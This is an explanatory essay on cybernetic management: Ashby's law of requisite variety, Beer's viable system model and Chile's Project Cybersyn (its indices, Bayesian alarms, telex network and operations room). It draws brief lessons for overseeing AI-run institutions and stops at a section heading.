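# Lessons from cybernetic economic management for institutions run by AI

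## Cybernetics, the viable system model and Chile in 1970

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. From late 1971 until a military coup ended the project in September 1973, the government of Chile tried to use cybernetics to manage much of the country's industry. The project, Cybersyn, was a network of telex machines and statistical software. Its designers wanted to give the government daily information about the newly nationalised factories while leaving those factories largely free to run themselves. The theory behind Cybersyn now appears in work on how people might govern institutions in which AI systems make many of the decisions.

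That theory consists of a small theorem about regulation, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956, and a model of organisation that the British management consultant Stafford Beer built on the theorem.

### Feedback, homeostasis and variety

Cybernetics began with the wartime problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns at where a plane was going to be, knowing only roughly where it had been. The historian Eden Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues went from this problem to a general theory of self-correcting control, which they thought would apply to organisms as well as machines. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described the subject as the study of what a thing does, largely regardless of what it is made of. The same vocabulary can therefore cover an automatic pilot,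 a reflex and a market. Ashby hoped cybernetics would be most useful for systems, such as the human economy, in which everything affects everything else and an investigator cannot vary one factor at a time.

In cybernetics, feedback is the return of part of a system's output to its input. Negative feedback counteracts a change and so tends to steady the system, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a warm room, while positive feedback amplifies the change. Homeostasis is a system's ability to keep its critical variables within safe limits when something unexpected disturbs it. Variety is the number of distinct states a system can be in, and cyberneticians use it to measure complexity.

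A system's variety, the number of states it can be in, grows quickly as parts are added. Beer's *Brain of the Firm* illustrates this with a row of lightbulbs, each either on or off. Five bulbs can show 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and forty can show more than a million million. The number of ways to connect what a system senses to what it does grows even faster. A device with two on-off inputs and two on-off outputs has four possible input patterns and four possible output patterns, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways of deciding which output pattern should follow each input pattern. A real firm has far more than two inputs. Beer concluded that nobody could ever work out the best set of connections in full, even with faster computers, which means that much of an organisation has to organise itself.

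### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's theorem, the law of requisite variety, sets a limit on what any regulator can achieve. Ashby introduced it as a game between two players. D, the disturbance, picks a row of a table, then R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. R's goal is to force the same good outcome whatever D does.

To keep the game from being too easy, no outcome may appear twice in the same column. This means that if R responds the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ. The number of different outcomes is therefore at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

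Suppose twelve different faults can occur at a cement works, its manager has four possible responses, and the same response to different faults always leads to different outcomes. Any plan that assigns one response to each fault must use at least one response for three or more faults, and those faults will lead to at least three different outcomes. The manager therefore cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12 ÷ 4 = 3. With six responses the minimum would be two, and holding the works to a single outcome would require at least twelve.

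Engineers usually write the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses). For the cement works, this gives about 3.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits, which is again three outcomes. This is only a minimum, and a manager with an unfavourable table or a bad plan will do worse.

The condition can fail, and the regulator can then achieve more with the same responses. If a works has a warehouse full of coal, for example, a delivery has the same effect whether it is two, three or four days late. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference from Principia Cybernetica Web, treats this as buffering and subtracts it as a further term. If buffers let the works absorb disturbances in groups of three, the minimum number of outcomes falls from three to one without any new responses. An organisation short of responses can therefore build up slack instead,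 or stop some of the disturbances from reaching the manager.

Ashby's law is secure as mathematics. He pointed out that it does not depend on experiment, since it concerns only how one can arrange entries in a rectangular table. It is harder to apply to governments, because nobody has counted the states of a national economy or checked how often the no-repeats condition holds there. In practice, Beer and later writers use the law as a rule of thumb that a head office with only a few controls cannot direct hundreds of factories in detail. The rule seems sound, but it is less certain than the theorem.

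Ashby also took the set of acceptable outcomes as given, so his theorem does not help decide who should choose them. Nor does it account for responses that a regulator has but never uses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates intrinsic variety, meaning what a system can do, from effective variety, meaning what it will do, and argues that only effective variety counts towards control. If a ministry has the legal power to dismiss a factory manager but would never use it, that power adds to the ministry's intrinsic variety but not to its effective variety.

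### One company, five systems

Beer wanted to know what an organisation needs to survive in a world with far more variety than its managers have. His answer, the viable system model, has five functions, whose arrangement he took from the human nervous system. Medina maps the model onto a Chilean state firm with three plants, which we can imagine are textile mills.

System 1 is operations, which here means the mills. Each mill deals with its own suppliers, machines and workers, and produces simple figures about energy, raw materials or attendance.

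System 2 is coordination. If all three mills buy from one yarn supplier, and each starts hoarding whenever another does, orders will swing between glut and shortage. Beer called this oscillation, and System 2 is meant to damp it. In the Chilean mapping, an information unit does this by carrying figures between the plants and up to the operations manager.

That manager, who is System 3 in the model, controls the day-to-day running of the three mills as a group and decides when one mill should give something up for the others.

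System 4 is planning for the future, including new products, new machinery and changes in the market. Beer thought most firms did this badly, and Medina notes that the vast majority of Chilean state enterprises had no such level.

System 5 sets policy, deciding what the company is for and how much it should produce. It also balances Systems 3 and 4, as *Serendipity with Generative AI* (2026) explains in applying the model to AI in organisations. This is necessary because the people running the current mills and the people planning future ones will rarely want the same things.

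If a loom breaks, the mill repairs it without needing to tell anyone higher up. If the trouble is bad enough to threaten the whole company and the operations manager has not fixed it within a set time, an alarm goes to the next level. Beer called this alarm an algedonic signal, after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Without such an alarm, Systems 4 and 5 stay out of production. Beer meant this design to respect Ashby's law by having the mills absorb most of the variety on the spot, so that the top level sees only what the lower levels could not handle.

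Beer openly acknowledged that the mills' freedom has limits. In his account, a division can do what it likes so long as it continues to belong to the whole, which means accepting the company's objectives, the coordinating rules of System 2 and the control of System 3. Accepting that control can have drastic consequences, since the other divisions may ask one division to shut down for the common good. Beer held that only the top of the company can settle such a conflict. Critics later asked whether the model's biological language hides this kind of power.

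The five systems are functions rather than positions on an organisation chart, so one person may perform several of them and several departments may share one. Beer offered the model as a diagnostic tool for finding out who, if anyone, performs each function. It is useful as a checklist but hard to test as a theory, because Beer also held that all viable organisations already have this structure, though some parts may be vestigial. If a company thrived with no visible System 4, a defender of the model could always say that it had a rudimentary one.

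### Recursion, from worker to nation

Beer added one more principle, recursion. Every viable system contains smaller viable systems and sits inside a larger one, and all of them have the same five-part structure. Beer compared this to biology, where every cell carries the genetic plan of the whole organism. He complained that managers rarely accept the principle and see the levels above and below as quite unlike their own, when the only real difference is seniority.

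Beer set out all the levels for Chile in November 1971. The individual worker belongs to a working group, the group to a department, the department to a plant, and the plant to an enterprise. Enterprises make up a sector such as food or textiles, and the sectors make up industry as a whole. Industry sits beside health, education and finance within the government, the government within the nation, and the nation within the world of nations. At each step the units below form System 1 of the unit above, so a textile company, with all five of its own systems, is part of its sector's System 1. Someone also fills System 5 at every level. Beer named the Minister of Economics for industry and the President for the government.

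Ashby's law affects how many levels of management are needed. Beer thought there were too many industrial sectors for one headquarters to handle. The government soon grouped them into four branches (heavy industry, light industry, consumer goods and materials), which added a level between headquarters and the sectors. Beer guessed that the reasons were political but approved anyway. Recursion also suited a poor country trying to move quickly, because levels with the same structure can all use one reporting format and one computer program.

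### Allende's Chile

Chile had kept constitutional government without a break since 1932, according to *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report of the US Senate's Church Committee. On 4 September 1970 Salvador Allende, a Marxist who had already stood for president three times, came first in the presidential election as the candidate of Popular Unity, a coalition of left-wing parties. By the report's figures, he won 36 percent of the vote and the conservative Jorge Alessandri won 35. Since nobody had a majority, the choice fell to Congress, which confirmed Allende but which the opposition still controlled.

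The CIA tried to provoke a military coup before Allende could take office. According to the Church Committee, it spent eight million dollars on covert action between the 1970 election and the coup of 1973. The United States also cut aid and used its influence to cut off Chile's foreign credit. A shortage of foreign currency later limited the machines that Cybersyn's builders could use.

Allende meant to change Chile's economy within its existing laws, starting with nationalisation. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* recounts that by the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 of the country's most important industrial firms. The government did not fully control the process. Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year were on the government's original list. In July 1971 the Christian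 Democrats, the large centre party, accused the government of abusing a Depression-era law. They said that workers loyal to the government would strike and stop production, and the state would then step in. They proposed an amendment that would have required a new act of Congress for every expropriation, but Allende disputed the amendment's legality.

After each takeover, the government sent in officials known as interventors to run the factory. The coalition divided these posts equally among its parties, without considering whether each party had enough competent people to fill them. Medina writes that many interventors were able and hard-working, but others lacked the skills and a few were corrupt. Communists complained that some had taken over the old bosses' houses and cars. In some plants, workers refused to take orders from a manager who belonged to a rival party, and ordinary decisions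 turned into political meetings.

Responsibility for all this fell on CORFO, the state development corporation. In Ashby's terms its disturbances were multiplying much faster than its responses. CORFO's third-ranking official was Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who, as a student, had worked for Beer's consulting firm on a contract in Chile and had read Beer's books. On 13 July 1971 Flores wrote to Beer, explaining that he could now apply "scientific views on management and organization" on a national scale, and asked for advice. Beer wanted to do more than advise, and offered to give up any existing retainer contract for the chance. The two met in London the following month and got by in a mixture of English, French and Latin. (Beer's fee, Medina records, was 500 dollars a day.)

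Beer arrived in Santiago on 4 November 1971, the government's first anniversary, and within about a week had agreed a plan with Flores's small team. On 12 November he explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. Allende insisted that the system be decentralised and anti-bureaucratic, and that workers take part in it. When Beer reached System 5, which his diagram reserved for the President alone, Allende leaned back and said, "at last, the people". This story rests on the memories of Beer and the interpreter.

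### Three questions for institutions run by AI

People who study AI-run institutions return to this episode because they face an acute form of Ashby's problem. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as software and payments, can take more actions than any human supervisor can follow. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for controlling such agents inside companies, draws on the law of requisite variety, recursion and Beer's alarm signals. It also cites an argument that a one-off audit can never be enough for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a possible advanced AI that is itself recursive, with models inside agents, agents inside platforms and platforms inside institutions. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) would have generative AI take on repetitive evaluation work in System 3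 of a university and leave policy to people. Most of this remains theory, but Chile is a rare case in which a government tried the ideas on a national economy, using working factories and facing hostile opponents.

Three questions apply to Chile and to every later case. Who controls the system, meaning who can change its aims and what it does? Where does power concentrate once the system is running? And who can check whoever is in charge, by inspecting or overruling their decisions or by removing them?

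In November 1971, before Cybersyn existed, it was already unclear who had authority over Chile's factories and who could check it. Interventors had formal control, but they could use it only where the workers would obey them. CORFO was gaining power. Flores later told Medina that he had not needed to convince anybody, since the project cost so little compared with the resources he controlled. Congress was the obvious check, but it was in dispute with the President over whether it could stop a takeover.

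## How Cybersyn was meant to work

In February 1973, while the project was still running, Beer described it to a British audience in a lecture called *Fanfare for Effective Freedom*, using the example of a limestone crusher in a cement plant in northern Chile. The plant would report on the crusher every day, and a persistent problem could eventually be reported to the President's Economic Council, though Beer hoped that would never happen. In his book, he uses a limestone crusher's daily output as an example of a figure that nobody should send to a minister. Much of Cybersyn's design is meant to keep such figures from reaching ministers.

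### A picture of the plant

CORFO first had teams of operational researchers, who apply mathematics to the running of organisations, decide which figures mattered. Each team was to draw a quantified flow chart of a plant, with a box for every important process and lines for the materials passing between them. Larger quantities were shown by larger boxes or thicker lines. Beer wanted the charts to highlight stocks of raw material, stocks of finished goods and any process that might become a bottleneck. In a cement plant, the crusher is an obvious candidate, since the plant can do little without crushed limestone.

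Gui Bonsiepe, a designer who had taught at the German design school in Ulm until it closed in 1968, set the rules for drawing the diagrams, including how a line should curve at a corner. The rules were this detailed because the diagrams had to be readable by people without training in accounts. Many foreign managers had left Chile when the state took over their firms, often taking the records with them, and workers' committees and interventors had replaced them.

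Ten or a dozen measures proved enough for a plant. One was meant to detect social unease, which Beer thought he could approximate by comparing the number of people on the payroll with the number who came to work. A plant could also add any measure it liked without telling anyone what it was, and the computer would monitor it with the others. This gave plants a modest freedom, since they still had to report the standard measures.

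The charts also determined what the computer would not monitor. If a crew kept up the crusher's tonnage by working in thick dust, the output figures would look good, and the harm might show up only later, in higher absenteeism. The researchers were told to build each chart with the people who worked in the plant and to get their agreement on the measures, but this did not always happen.

### Actuality, capability and potentiality

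Tons of limestone cannot be added to metres of cloth, so firms usually convert such quantities into money. Beer thought cost figures hid the damage a manager could do to a firm's future, so he used three levels of achievement instead. Actuality is what the plant is doing now. Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if people really worked at it. Potentiality is what it ought to be doing if it developed its resources and removed the constraints, using only methods already known to be feasible.

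In the lecture's example, capability is 800,000 tons, potentiality is 1,000,000 tons, and actual output, or actuality, is 600,000 tons. Three indices compare these figures. Latency is capability divided by potentiality, or 0.8. Productivity is actuality divided by capability, or 0.75. Performance is actuality divided by potentiality, or 0.6, which is also the product of latency and productivity. For a measure on which less is better, such as the number of workers a job needs, the fractions are inverted so that an index of 1 always means full achievement.

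The reason for having three indices appears when a manager changes the plant's capability and leaves output alone:

| | Actuality | Capability | Productivity | Latency | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600,000 | 800,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After dismissing skilled mechanics | 600,000 | 650,000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| After retraining the crew | 600,000 | 900,000 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

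The manager who dismisses the mechanics will probably report higher profits this year, and productivity has risen. Only the fall in latency shows that something is wrong. Beer had this sort of cost-cutter in mind and thought that nobody would ever detect one from orthodox accounts. The last row is more awkward for Beer, because productivity falls when a manager has just done something useful, and anyone who watches only that index will draw the wrong conclusion.

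All of this depends on capability and potentiality, which nobody can measure directly. Beer expected severe arguments about them and conceded that the values would be somewhat arbitrary. He argued that nobody could change them arbitrarily once they were set, so changes in an index would be meaningful even if its level was not. This works for tracking one crusher over time, but much less well for comparing two plants, because a committee that had bargained for a low capability figure would look more productive than an equally good committee that had been honest.

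### By telex to Santiago

Each day the plant would send its actual figures by telex, a network of teleprinters that exchanged typed messages. Beer would have preferred to put a small computer in every factory, but Chile had no such machines and no foreign currency to buy them. The team requisitioned telex machines and connected them through microwave links originally built for tracking satellites. These links ran from Arica in the far north to Puerto Montt in the south, and radio covered the distance from there to Punta Arenas. The designers called this network Cybernet. It let factories contact one another as well as Santiago, where two mainframes, an IBM 360/50 and a Burroughs 3500, were available for the calculations.

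Because money was short, the system had a very centralised set of machines, although its designers thought of it as decentralised. Medina describes a system for keeping the government informed so that it could respond to crises, while Beer emphasised making computing power available to the workers' committees. The same network could do either job, depending on the rules about who received what.

In Santiago the crusher's figure went into Cyberstride, a suite of programs that a team at the London office of the consultants Arthur Andersen had begun writing in January 1972. Cyberstride first checked whether the figure was plausible given the earlier ones, using an initial sample of about sixty values. A check like this should catch errors such as an extra zero typed by an operator. The program then looked up the stored capability and potentiality, calculated the three indices, and transformed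 them mathematically to correct the skew that ratios with a maximum of 1 tend to have. The next step, determining whether the new figure was significant, was the hard part.

Beer wanted the computer to discard the data once it had extracted any warning, because he feared creating a huge bureaucracy. But for the time being, the team arranged to keep the figures to compare them with those in an existing government plan.

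### Blip, slope or step

Suppose the crusher's productivity has been around 0.75 for weeks, and on Monday it drops to 0.65. A truck may have broken down, in which case productivity will return to normal on Tuesday. A worn part may be starting to fail, in which case the index will keep falling. Or the plant may have lost one of its two shifts, and the index will stay around 0.65. If the computer raised an alarm after every bad day, managers would soon ignore the alarms. If it waited for a month's average, it would be little better than the economic statistics Beer wanted to replace.

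The team had already chosen a mathematical method when Alan Dunsmuir, who managed the work in London, telephoned Beer late one night to ask whether he had seen a new paper. *A Bayesian Approach to Short Term Forecasting*, by the statisticians Harrison and Stevens, had appeared in December 1971. Beer stayed up all night reading it, and the next day the team replaced their method with the one in the paper, although nobody yet knew how it would perform.

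Harrison and Stevens had noticed that sudden changes tended to upset conventional forecasting systems, so they built such changes into their model. In the model, each day's figure is an underlying level plus random noise, and the level changes from day to day by an amount called the slope. A new figure has four possible explanations: nothing has changed except for ordinary noise; the noise was unusually large for one day (a blip); the slope has changed; or the level has jumped (a step). Each time a figure arrives, the program calculates the probability of each explanation.

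It does so with Bayes' rule. For an explanation k and a new figure y,

P(k | y) = P(k) × f(y | k) ÷ Σ P(j) × f(y | j)

Here P(k) is the probability of explanation k before the figure y arrived, and f(y | k) is the height of a bell curve at y, which measures how well the explanation fits the figure. Dividing by the sum over all four explanations makes the new probabilities add up to one.

This example uses invented settings and leaves out the transformation of the index. The program forecasts a value of 0.75, but the actual value is 0.65. With ordinary noise alone, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 0.02. It rises to 0.08 for a blip or a step, but only to 0.03 for a change of slope, because a new slope has had only a day to take effect.

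| Explanation | Probability before | Fit to 0.65 | Before × fit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.04% |
| Blip | 0.06 | 2.28 | 0.137 | 74.6% |
| Change of slope | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| Step | 0.02 | 2.28 | 0.046 | 24.9% |

"No change" was by far the most likely explanation at first, but it is now very unlikely. Monday's figure fits a blip and a step equally well, so a blip is three times as likely as a step only because blips were three times as common to begin with.

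Tuesday's figure helps show whether Monday's was a blip or a step. Suppose Tuesday's is 0.66. If Monday was a blip, the index should have returned to about 0.75, and a reading of 0.66 would require a second chance drop, so the fit is only about 0.22. If Monday was a step, the program predicts about 0.656, and the fit is about 13.4. For a change of slope, the fit is about 9. Multiplying each fit by Monday's probability for that explanation gives 0.16 for the blip, 3.33 for the step and 0.05 for the slope. The step's share of the total, about 94 percent, is its new probability. If Tuesday's figure had been 0.74, the probability of a blip would have been about 99 percent.

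The method also appealed to Beer because it becomes more sensitive when the figures suggest a possible step change. The estimate of the current level is then less certain, so the program gives the next few figures more weight. The program also produces a spread of possible forecasts instead of a single number.

The method also suited a country in upheaval. *Forecasting* (1983), a paper for actuaries that favours the Bayesian approach, criticises the standard alternative for needing a long run of past data to choose a model and more data to change it. Chile's newly nationalised plants had little time to collect that much data.

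Someone still has to choose the starting probabilities and the spreads. Suppose an engineer thinks steps are ten times rarer than in the table and sets their probability at 0.002 instead of 0.02. After the same two bad days, the probability of a step is about 66 percent instead of 94. If the alarm sounds at 90 percent, only the table's setting alerts the manager to the crusher on Tuesday. In practice the engineers had to tune each series of figures separately, and in May 1972, when computer time was short, eight series took them a week.

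Better mathematics has not removed this choice. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) addresses a problem similar to the crusher's, monitoring a process that may go wrong and then recover. Even the simplest case requires prior assumptions about when a change might come and what the process looks like before and after. When Harrison and Stevens later set out their own method in more general form, they counted the formal inclusion of the forecaster in the forecasting system as one of its main features.

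### The alarm and its clock

If Cyberstride classifies the drop as real, it sends a warning back to the plant. Beer claimed in the lecture that only the manager responsible for the crusher sees it, and not the firm that owns the plant, CORFO or the minister. The plant gets the first chance to fix the problem because it is a viable system in its own right. Beer wrote that autonomy protected it from the "nosey‐parkerdom" of the level above.

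A warning to a plant would also start a clock. For every index, the researchers were to agree with the workers' committee on a recovery time, meaning how long the plant could reasonably take to fix a problem. If the index recovered within that time, nobody else would be told. If it did not, the warning would automatically become an algedonic signal and go up to the firm. If the firm could not help promptly enough, the signal would go on to the sector, then to the branch, and then towards the minister and the President's council. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if a plant's signal ever reached the minister, because every level of management in between would have failed.

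The system sends the alarm automatically, because Beer recognised that managers might be too cocksure, too lazy or too corrupt to report a problem themselves. The alarm does not prescribe a remedy. The manager may repair the crusher, borrow a machine or reorganise the shifts, and the level above needs to know only whether the index has recovered.

Beer saw that the system could become oppressive at this point. If the clock were set to an hour, the firm would be running the crusher, while a setting of a year would make the alarm practically useless. He believed that people would readily accept automatic reporting of their difficulties if they controlled its settings. But if a committee can lengthen its own clock whenever it likes, it can put off the alarm indefinitely, and a lazy or corrupt manager is as safe as before. If it needs permission from above, the plant's freedom depends on superiors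 who can refuse to change the setting. An agreement made once, when the researchers visit, does not settle whether the committee can later change the clock on its own.

The privacy of the first warning also depended on a rule about where the computer sent its messages. The crusher's figures were in Santiago as soon as the telex arrived, and nothing in the network itself would stop a determined official from asking for them.

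### From the plant to the nation

Higher levels also needed regular information, or they would have learned about industry only from alarms. Beer's team called an index from the shop floor an atom and a weighted combination of atoms a molecule. Higher levels received s-molecules for a sector and r-molecules for a branch (*rama* in Spanish). Each level was to agree with the one below on what went into its molecules, draw its own flow chart, and run its molecular indices through Cyberstride. Warnings from those indices would then go to that level first, just as warnings about the crusher went first to the plant.

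Molecules, the combined indices, can hide trouble at a single plant. Suppose the cement firm has a second crusher, with a capability of 1,200,000 tons and an output of 1,020,000. Before the drop, the two crushers together produced 1,620,000 tons out of a possible 2,000,000, for a combined productivity of 0.81. When the northern crusher falls to 0.65 (520,000 tons), the combined figure falls to 0.77. In a sector with a total capability of ten million tons, the same loss moves the index by only 0.008, and Cyberstride worked with two-digit ratios. A crisis at the plant would barely register at the sector level, so the design needed the algedonic signal, which reports the original problem upwards without averaging it.

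Beer admitted that the method for combining indices was rather rough. All the real information about production came from the plants, and there was no production to observe at the sector level. His colleague Juan Bulnes worked out a scheme for indices arranged as a tree, in which each index feeds into only one combined index. In real industries an index may feed into several, as when a crusher's output counts towards both an index for building materials and one for energy use. Beer thought the team might still lack the mathematics for such cases.

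Weights are also a matter of policy. If a sector's plants are weighted by tonnage, a small plant that employs most of a town will barely count. A minister who wanted to protect jobs would choose different weights from one who wanted more cement, and neither choice would be a statistical error.

### Can anyone compute the right amount of autonomy?

In the lecture, Beer said this had led him to believe that a computable function fixes how much centralisation is compatible with both effectiveness and freedom, at every level of recursion. His view differs from the usual argument, which treats centralisation as a matter of political taste, with freedom at one end and efficiency at the other.

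Beer's argument was roughly that a plant with no obligations to the whole is no longer part of it, and if enough plants behave that way, the industry stops being a system. But plants also need some freedom, because otherwise they have to send every problem up to headquarters, which by Ashby's law does not have the variety to deal with them. Beer claimed that Cybersyn offered the most decentralisation consistent with cohesion, with each plant giving up only as much freedom as the whole needed to hold together.

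The first half of this argument is persuasive. Both extremes fail, and the right balance depends on facts people can measure, such as how quickly faults spread from one plant to the next. It is harder to see how anyone computes the rest. Suppose the northern plant receives a hundred warnings a year, and deals with eighty of them within three days and ninety-five within seven. Twenty problems go up to the firm if the limit is three days and only five if it is seven, but those five wait four days longer for help. A computer can find the best limit once somebody says how much a day's lost limestone matters compared with an unwanted visit from head office, but that comparison is what people were arguing about.

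Given its settings, Cybersyn could compute when a plant's autonomy ran out. The researchers and engineers had a large influence on those settings, from the choice of measures to the sensitivity of the filter, and a workers' committee would have found some of their choices hard to question. A committee is much less likely to dispute the prior probability of a step change in the data than whether three days is long enough to mend a crusher. Critics soon complained that Beer had redefined liberty as a form of control, but even someone who accepts his definition can ask who is allowed to change these settings.

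### A laboratory for the economy

Beer's tool for System 4 questions, such as whether Chile should build more cement plants, was CHECO (from "Chilean economy"), a computer simulation of how industry and the wider economy might develop. Most planners of the time relied on input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. Beer objected that such tables are static, handle chance badly and take the structure of the economy largely for granted, when changing that structure was the whole purpose of Allende's government.

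CHECO used DYNAMO, a simulation language associated with Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A DYNAMO model consists of stocks, such as foreign reserves, and flows that fill or drain them, such as exports and imports. The computer calculates the flows from the current stocks, updates the stocks, and repeats for as many simulated years as the user chooses. This makes it easy to add a feedback loop and see its effects. Beer particularly hoped to find traps that no single reform could break, such as export earnings paying for services to an elite that consumed a great deal and saved little.

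By September 1972 the team had an experimental model that covered national income, inflation and foreign exchange. Its members said they were learning the trade, and nobody was anxious to rely on the results. Beer blamed the data, because national statistics were out of date by varying amounts. He wanted to feed Cyberstride's output into the model every day and rerun a ten-year simulation each time, but nobody had ever done this, and his team never did. Fresher data would have helped with one source of error, but a model can be wrong about how the economy works even with current data.

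### The operations room

People remember Cybersyn for its hexagonal room, which was ten metres across. No government office was big enough for it, so the team leased a building that had once housed *Reader's Digest*. The room was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973.

One wall held an animated picture of the viable system model, two metres high, with flashing red lights for algedonic signals. Beside it were two screens for warnings, one for the organisation under discussion and one for alarms from below. People had to work these screens by hand because there was no money for the electronics, though they looked automatic. Three more screens showed flow charts and other pictures from a store of 1,200 slides. Another wall had the CHECO model, laid out in flexible lines that people could rearrange during a meeting to try a different policy.

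People called up the slides with buttons in the arms of their chairs. Five on-off buttons were enough to choose from a list of thirty titles, about as many as the designers thought a person could take in on one screen. Beer insisted on large knobs with strong springs that people could thump. He meant the room as a prototype for workers' committees, and the team had discussed a factory to make operations rooms for every plant and enterprise in the country.

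If the crusher's signal ever reached the room, ministers there could see where the trouble had started, bring up the plant's flow chart and compare it with others. The room's screens, like the software, were limited to what the researchers had included in the chart.

### Meters for the people

Beer left the sixth wall blank for a large dial that would show ministers, as they talked, what the public thought of them.

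This was part of a plan for citizens called Cyberfolk. Beer again started from Ashby's law. Television let a government say far more to its people, and far more often, while the people still answered through parties and occasional elections. He predicted that this imbalance would lead to demonstrations, violence or possibly revolt. He thought opinion polls and referendums would not fix it, because whoever writes the questions decides what people can say, and respondents may lie if they fear being identified.

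Beer's alternative was to let people show how satisfied they were without answering questions or giving reasons. Groups of citizens around the country would watch a broadcast from the operations room, with about one algedonic meter for every three people, and turn a knob anywhere between complete satisfaction and complete disquiet. The system would add up the meters' voltages and show the total on a dial in the room and on the viewers' screens. A minister could see the public's mood sink, and would know that the public could see it too. Beer also planned a factory version, with a meter in each section and the total displayed at the entrance and in the boss's office.

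Adding up voltages loses a lot of information. If half the country is delighted and the other half is furious, the dial gives the same reading as if everybody were indifferent, and Chile in 1972 was much closer to divided than indifferent. The plan also did not oblige anyone to act on a low reading or let the public choose the topic of the broadcast. Beer worried more about timing, because people may take a long while to see where a policy leads, and a government that follows their first reaction could swing wildly between policies.

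Nobody built the national scheme, and the government fell before the factory experiment could begin. Beer's son Simon, an electronic engineer, made ten meters, and about fifteen project members tried them out during a colleague's lecture. The lecturer found it exciting, and remarked that speakers probably stay calm only because they don't know how their audience is reacting. The audience quickly worked out how to rig the system, and coordinated to throw the lecturer off by swinging the needle from approval to disapproval and back. Beer was not sure that forbidding such coalitions would help, since a democratic assembly without them might well be sterile.

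## How Cybersyn was used, 1972–1973

Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, four and a half months after Beer arrived in Santiago. Beer telexed Ron Anderton, who was building the CHECO simulator in England, that the team had done the impossible. Medina found that Beer had titled an early timetable "Programme Beat-the-Clock". The team wanted thirty firms on line by August and the whole system working by October.

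The March run was a trial. The London consultants had written temporary programs to prove the idea, and ECOM, the state computer company, used them to simulate the daily routine that would come later. Medina explains that the routine itself required Chilean engineers to write permanent programs and operational researchers to model every firm. The team had grown from ten people to thirty-five by then, still few for what became several hundred firms.

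### Once a day

Beer's early reports described a tool for controlling the economy in real time, but each firm sent its figures only once a day. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team at ECOM, remembered that constantly having to remind managers to send them was very frustrating. The team sometimes won managers over by offering to install a free telex machine. Roberto Cañete, Beer's interpreter and a member of the team, recalled that owners of private factories asked to join so they could get one too. Managers who joined for the telex machine may not have cared much about the indices.

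Gómez-Venegas (2023), in *Frictions*, reconstructs the daily reporting procedure from technical manuals, archives and interviews. ECOM gave every measure a code. The code for one textile firm's polyester stock had TEX for the sector, then five letters for the firm, then an abbreviation for the stock. Someone at the factory, probably in a department run by an engineer, wrote the day's value on a form in pen. Gómez-Venegas's informed guess is that a secretary then typed it into the teleprinter.

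The computer added a further delay. The project started on ECOM's best machine, the IBM 360/50, which many other state bodies also needed, and results sometimes took more than 48 hours. A warning about Monday's output would then have arrived on Wednesday at the earliest. Such a warning is useless for a broken crusher, because the manager can already see that it has stopped. The delay matters less when a machine is slowly wearing out, since a trend that develops over weeks will still be there two days later. But Beer had promised much more than early notice of slow trends.

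Historians disagree about whether Cyberstride stayed on the IBM mainframe. In Medina's account, the delays led the team to move it to a less busy machine, the Burroughs 3500. Álvarez, in a history of ECOM, adds that Benadof's group made the move quickly and with some difficulty, and that the new version was ready in the last months of 1972. Later research suggests that the software stayed on the IBM throughout. Wolfgang Ernst, in another chapter of the collection that Gómez-Venegas edited, also mentions only one IBM mainframe available to the project. The account of a move seems more likely, since it is specific about who did the work and why, whereas Ernst mentions the machine only in passing. If the software stayed on the IBM, it is also hard to see what would have ended the delays.

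The prototype operations room was completed later still, at the end of December 1972, because the team had trouble finding a building and a British supplier delivered equipment late. Even then it could do very little. On 30 December, Flores took Allende and General Carlos Prats, the interior minister, to see it. Medina (2012), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, describes Allende sitting in one of the chairs and pressing a button. Beer wrote a speech for Allende to give at the room's opening, but Allende never gave it, and the room never went into service. CHECO never got past the experimental stage either. The telex network was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly.

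### A quarter of the firms, or twenty factories

In May 1973 Allende told Congress that 26.7 percent of the nationalised firms had joined the system to some degree, and that these firms earned half the sector's revenue. Medina puts their number at more than a hundred. Benadof gave a much lower figure in 2019, when he told Gómez-Venegas that the system had encoded, transmitted and processed data from about twenty factories.

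If a hundred firms made up 26.7 percent of the total, the state had about 375 firms. Twenty factories would then represent about 5 percent of them, even if each factory belonged to a different firm.

Both figures may be right, because they probably count different things. A firm with a telex machine and a half-finished flow chart had joined "to some degree", but Cyberstride could not yet monitor it. Modelling was slow, since an engineer had to visit each factory and work out its flow chart by hand. Allende also had a reason to prefer the larger number, as he was addressing an opposition-controlled Congress. Benadof was recalling events from 46 years earlier, so his figure may be inaccurate, but it is still the better guide to how much of industry the software monitored. Allende's figure is closer to showing how far the network reached.

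There is a smaller dispute about the telex machines. Medina gives the usual story, that the state telecommunications company, ENTEL, had 400 of them in storage, bought by the previous government and never installed. Gómez-Venegas doubts this because an inventory from April 1973 lists only 265 machines at ENTEL, 50 of them in stock. The postal and telegraph company had 1,063, with 182 in stock, so Gómez-Venegas thinks that any unused machines the project found were fewer and came from there. The stock figures are weak evidence, since by April 1973 the project had been putting machines into factories for about a year. ENTEL's total is harder to reconcile with the usual story, unless the company had transferred many of its machines to another organization.

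### Where the warnings went

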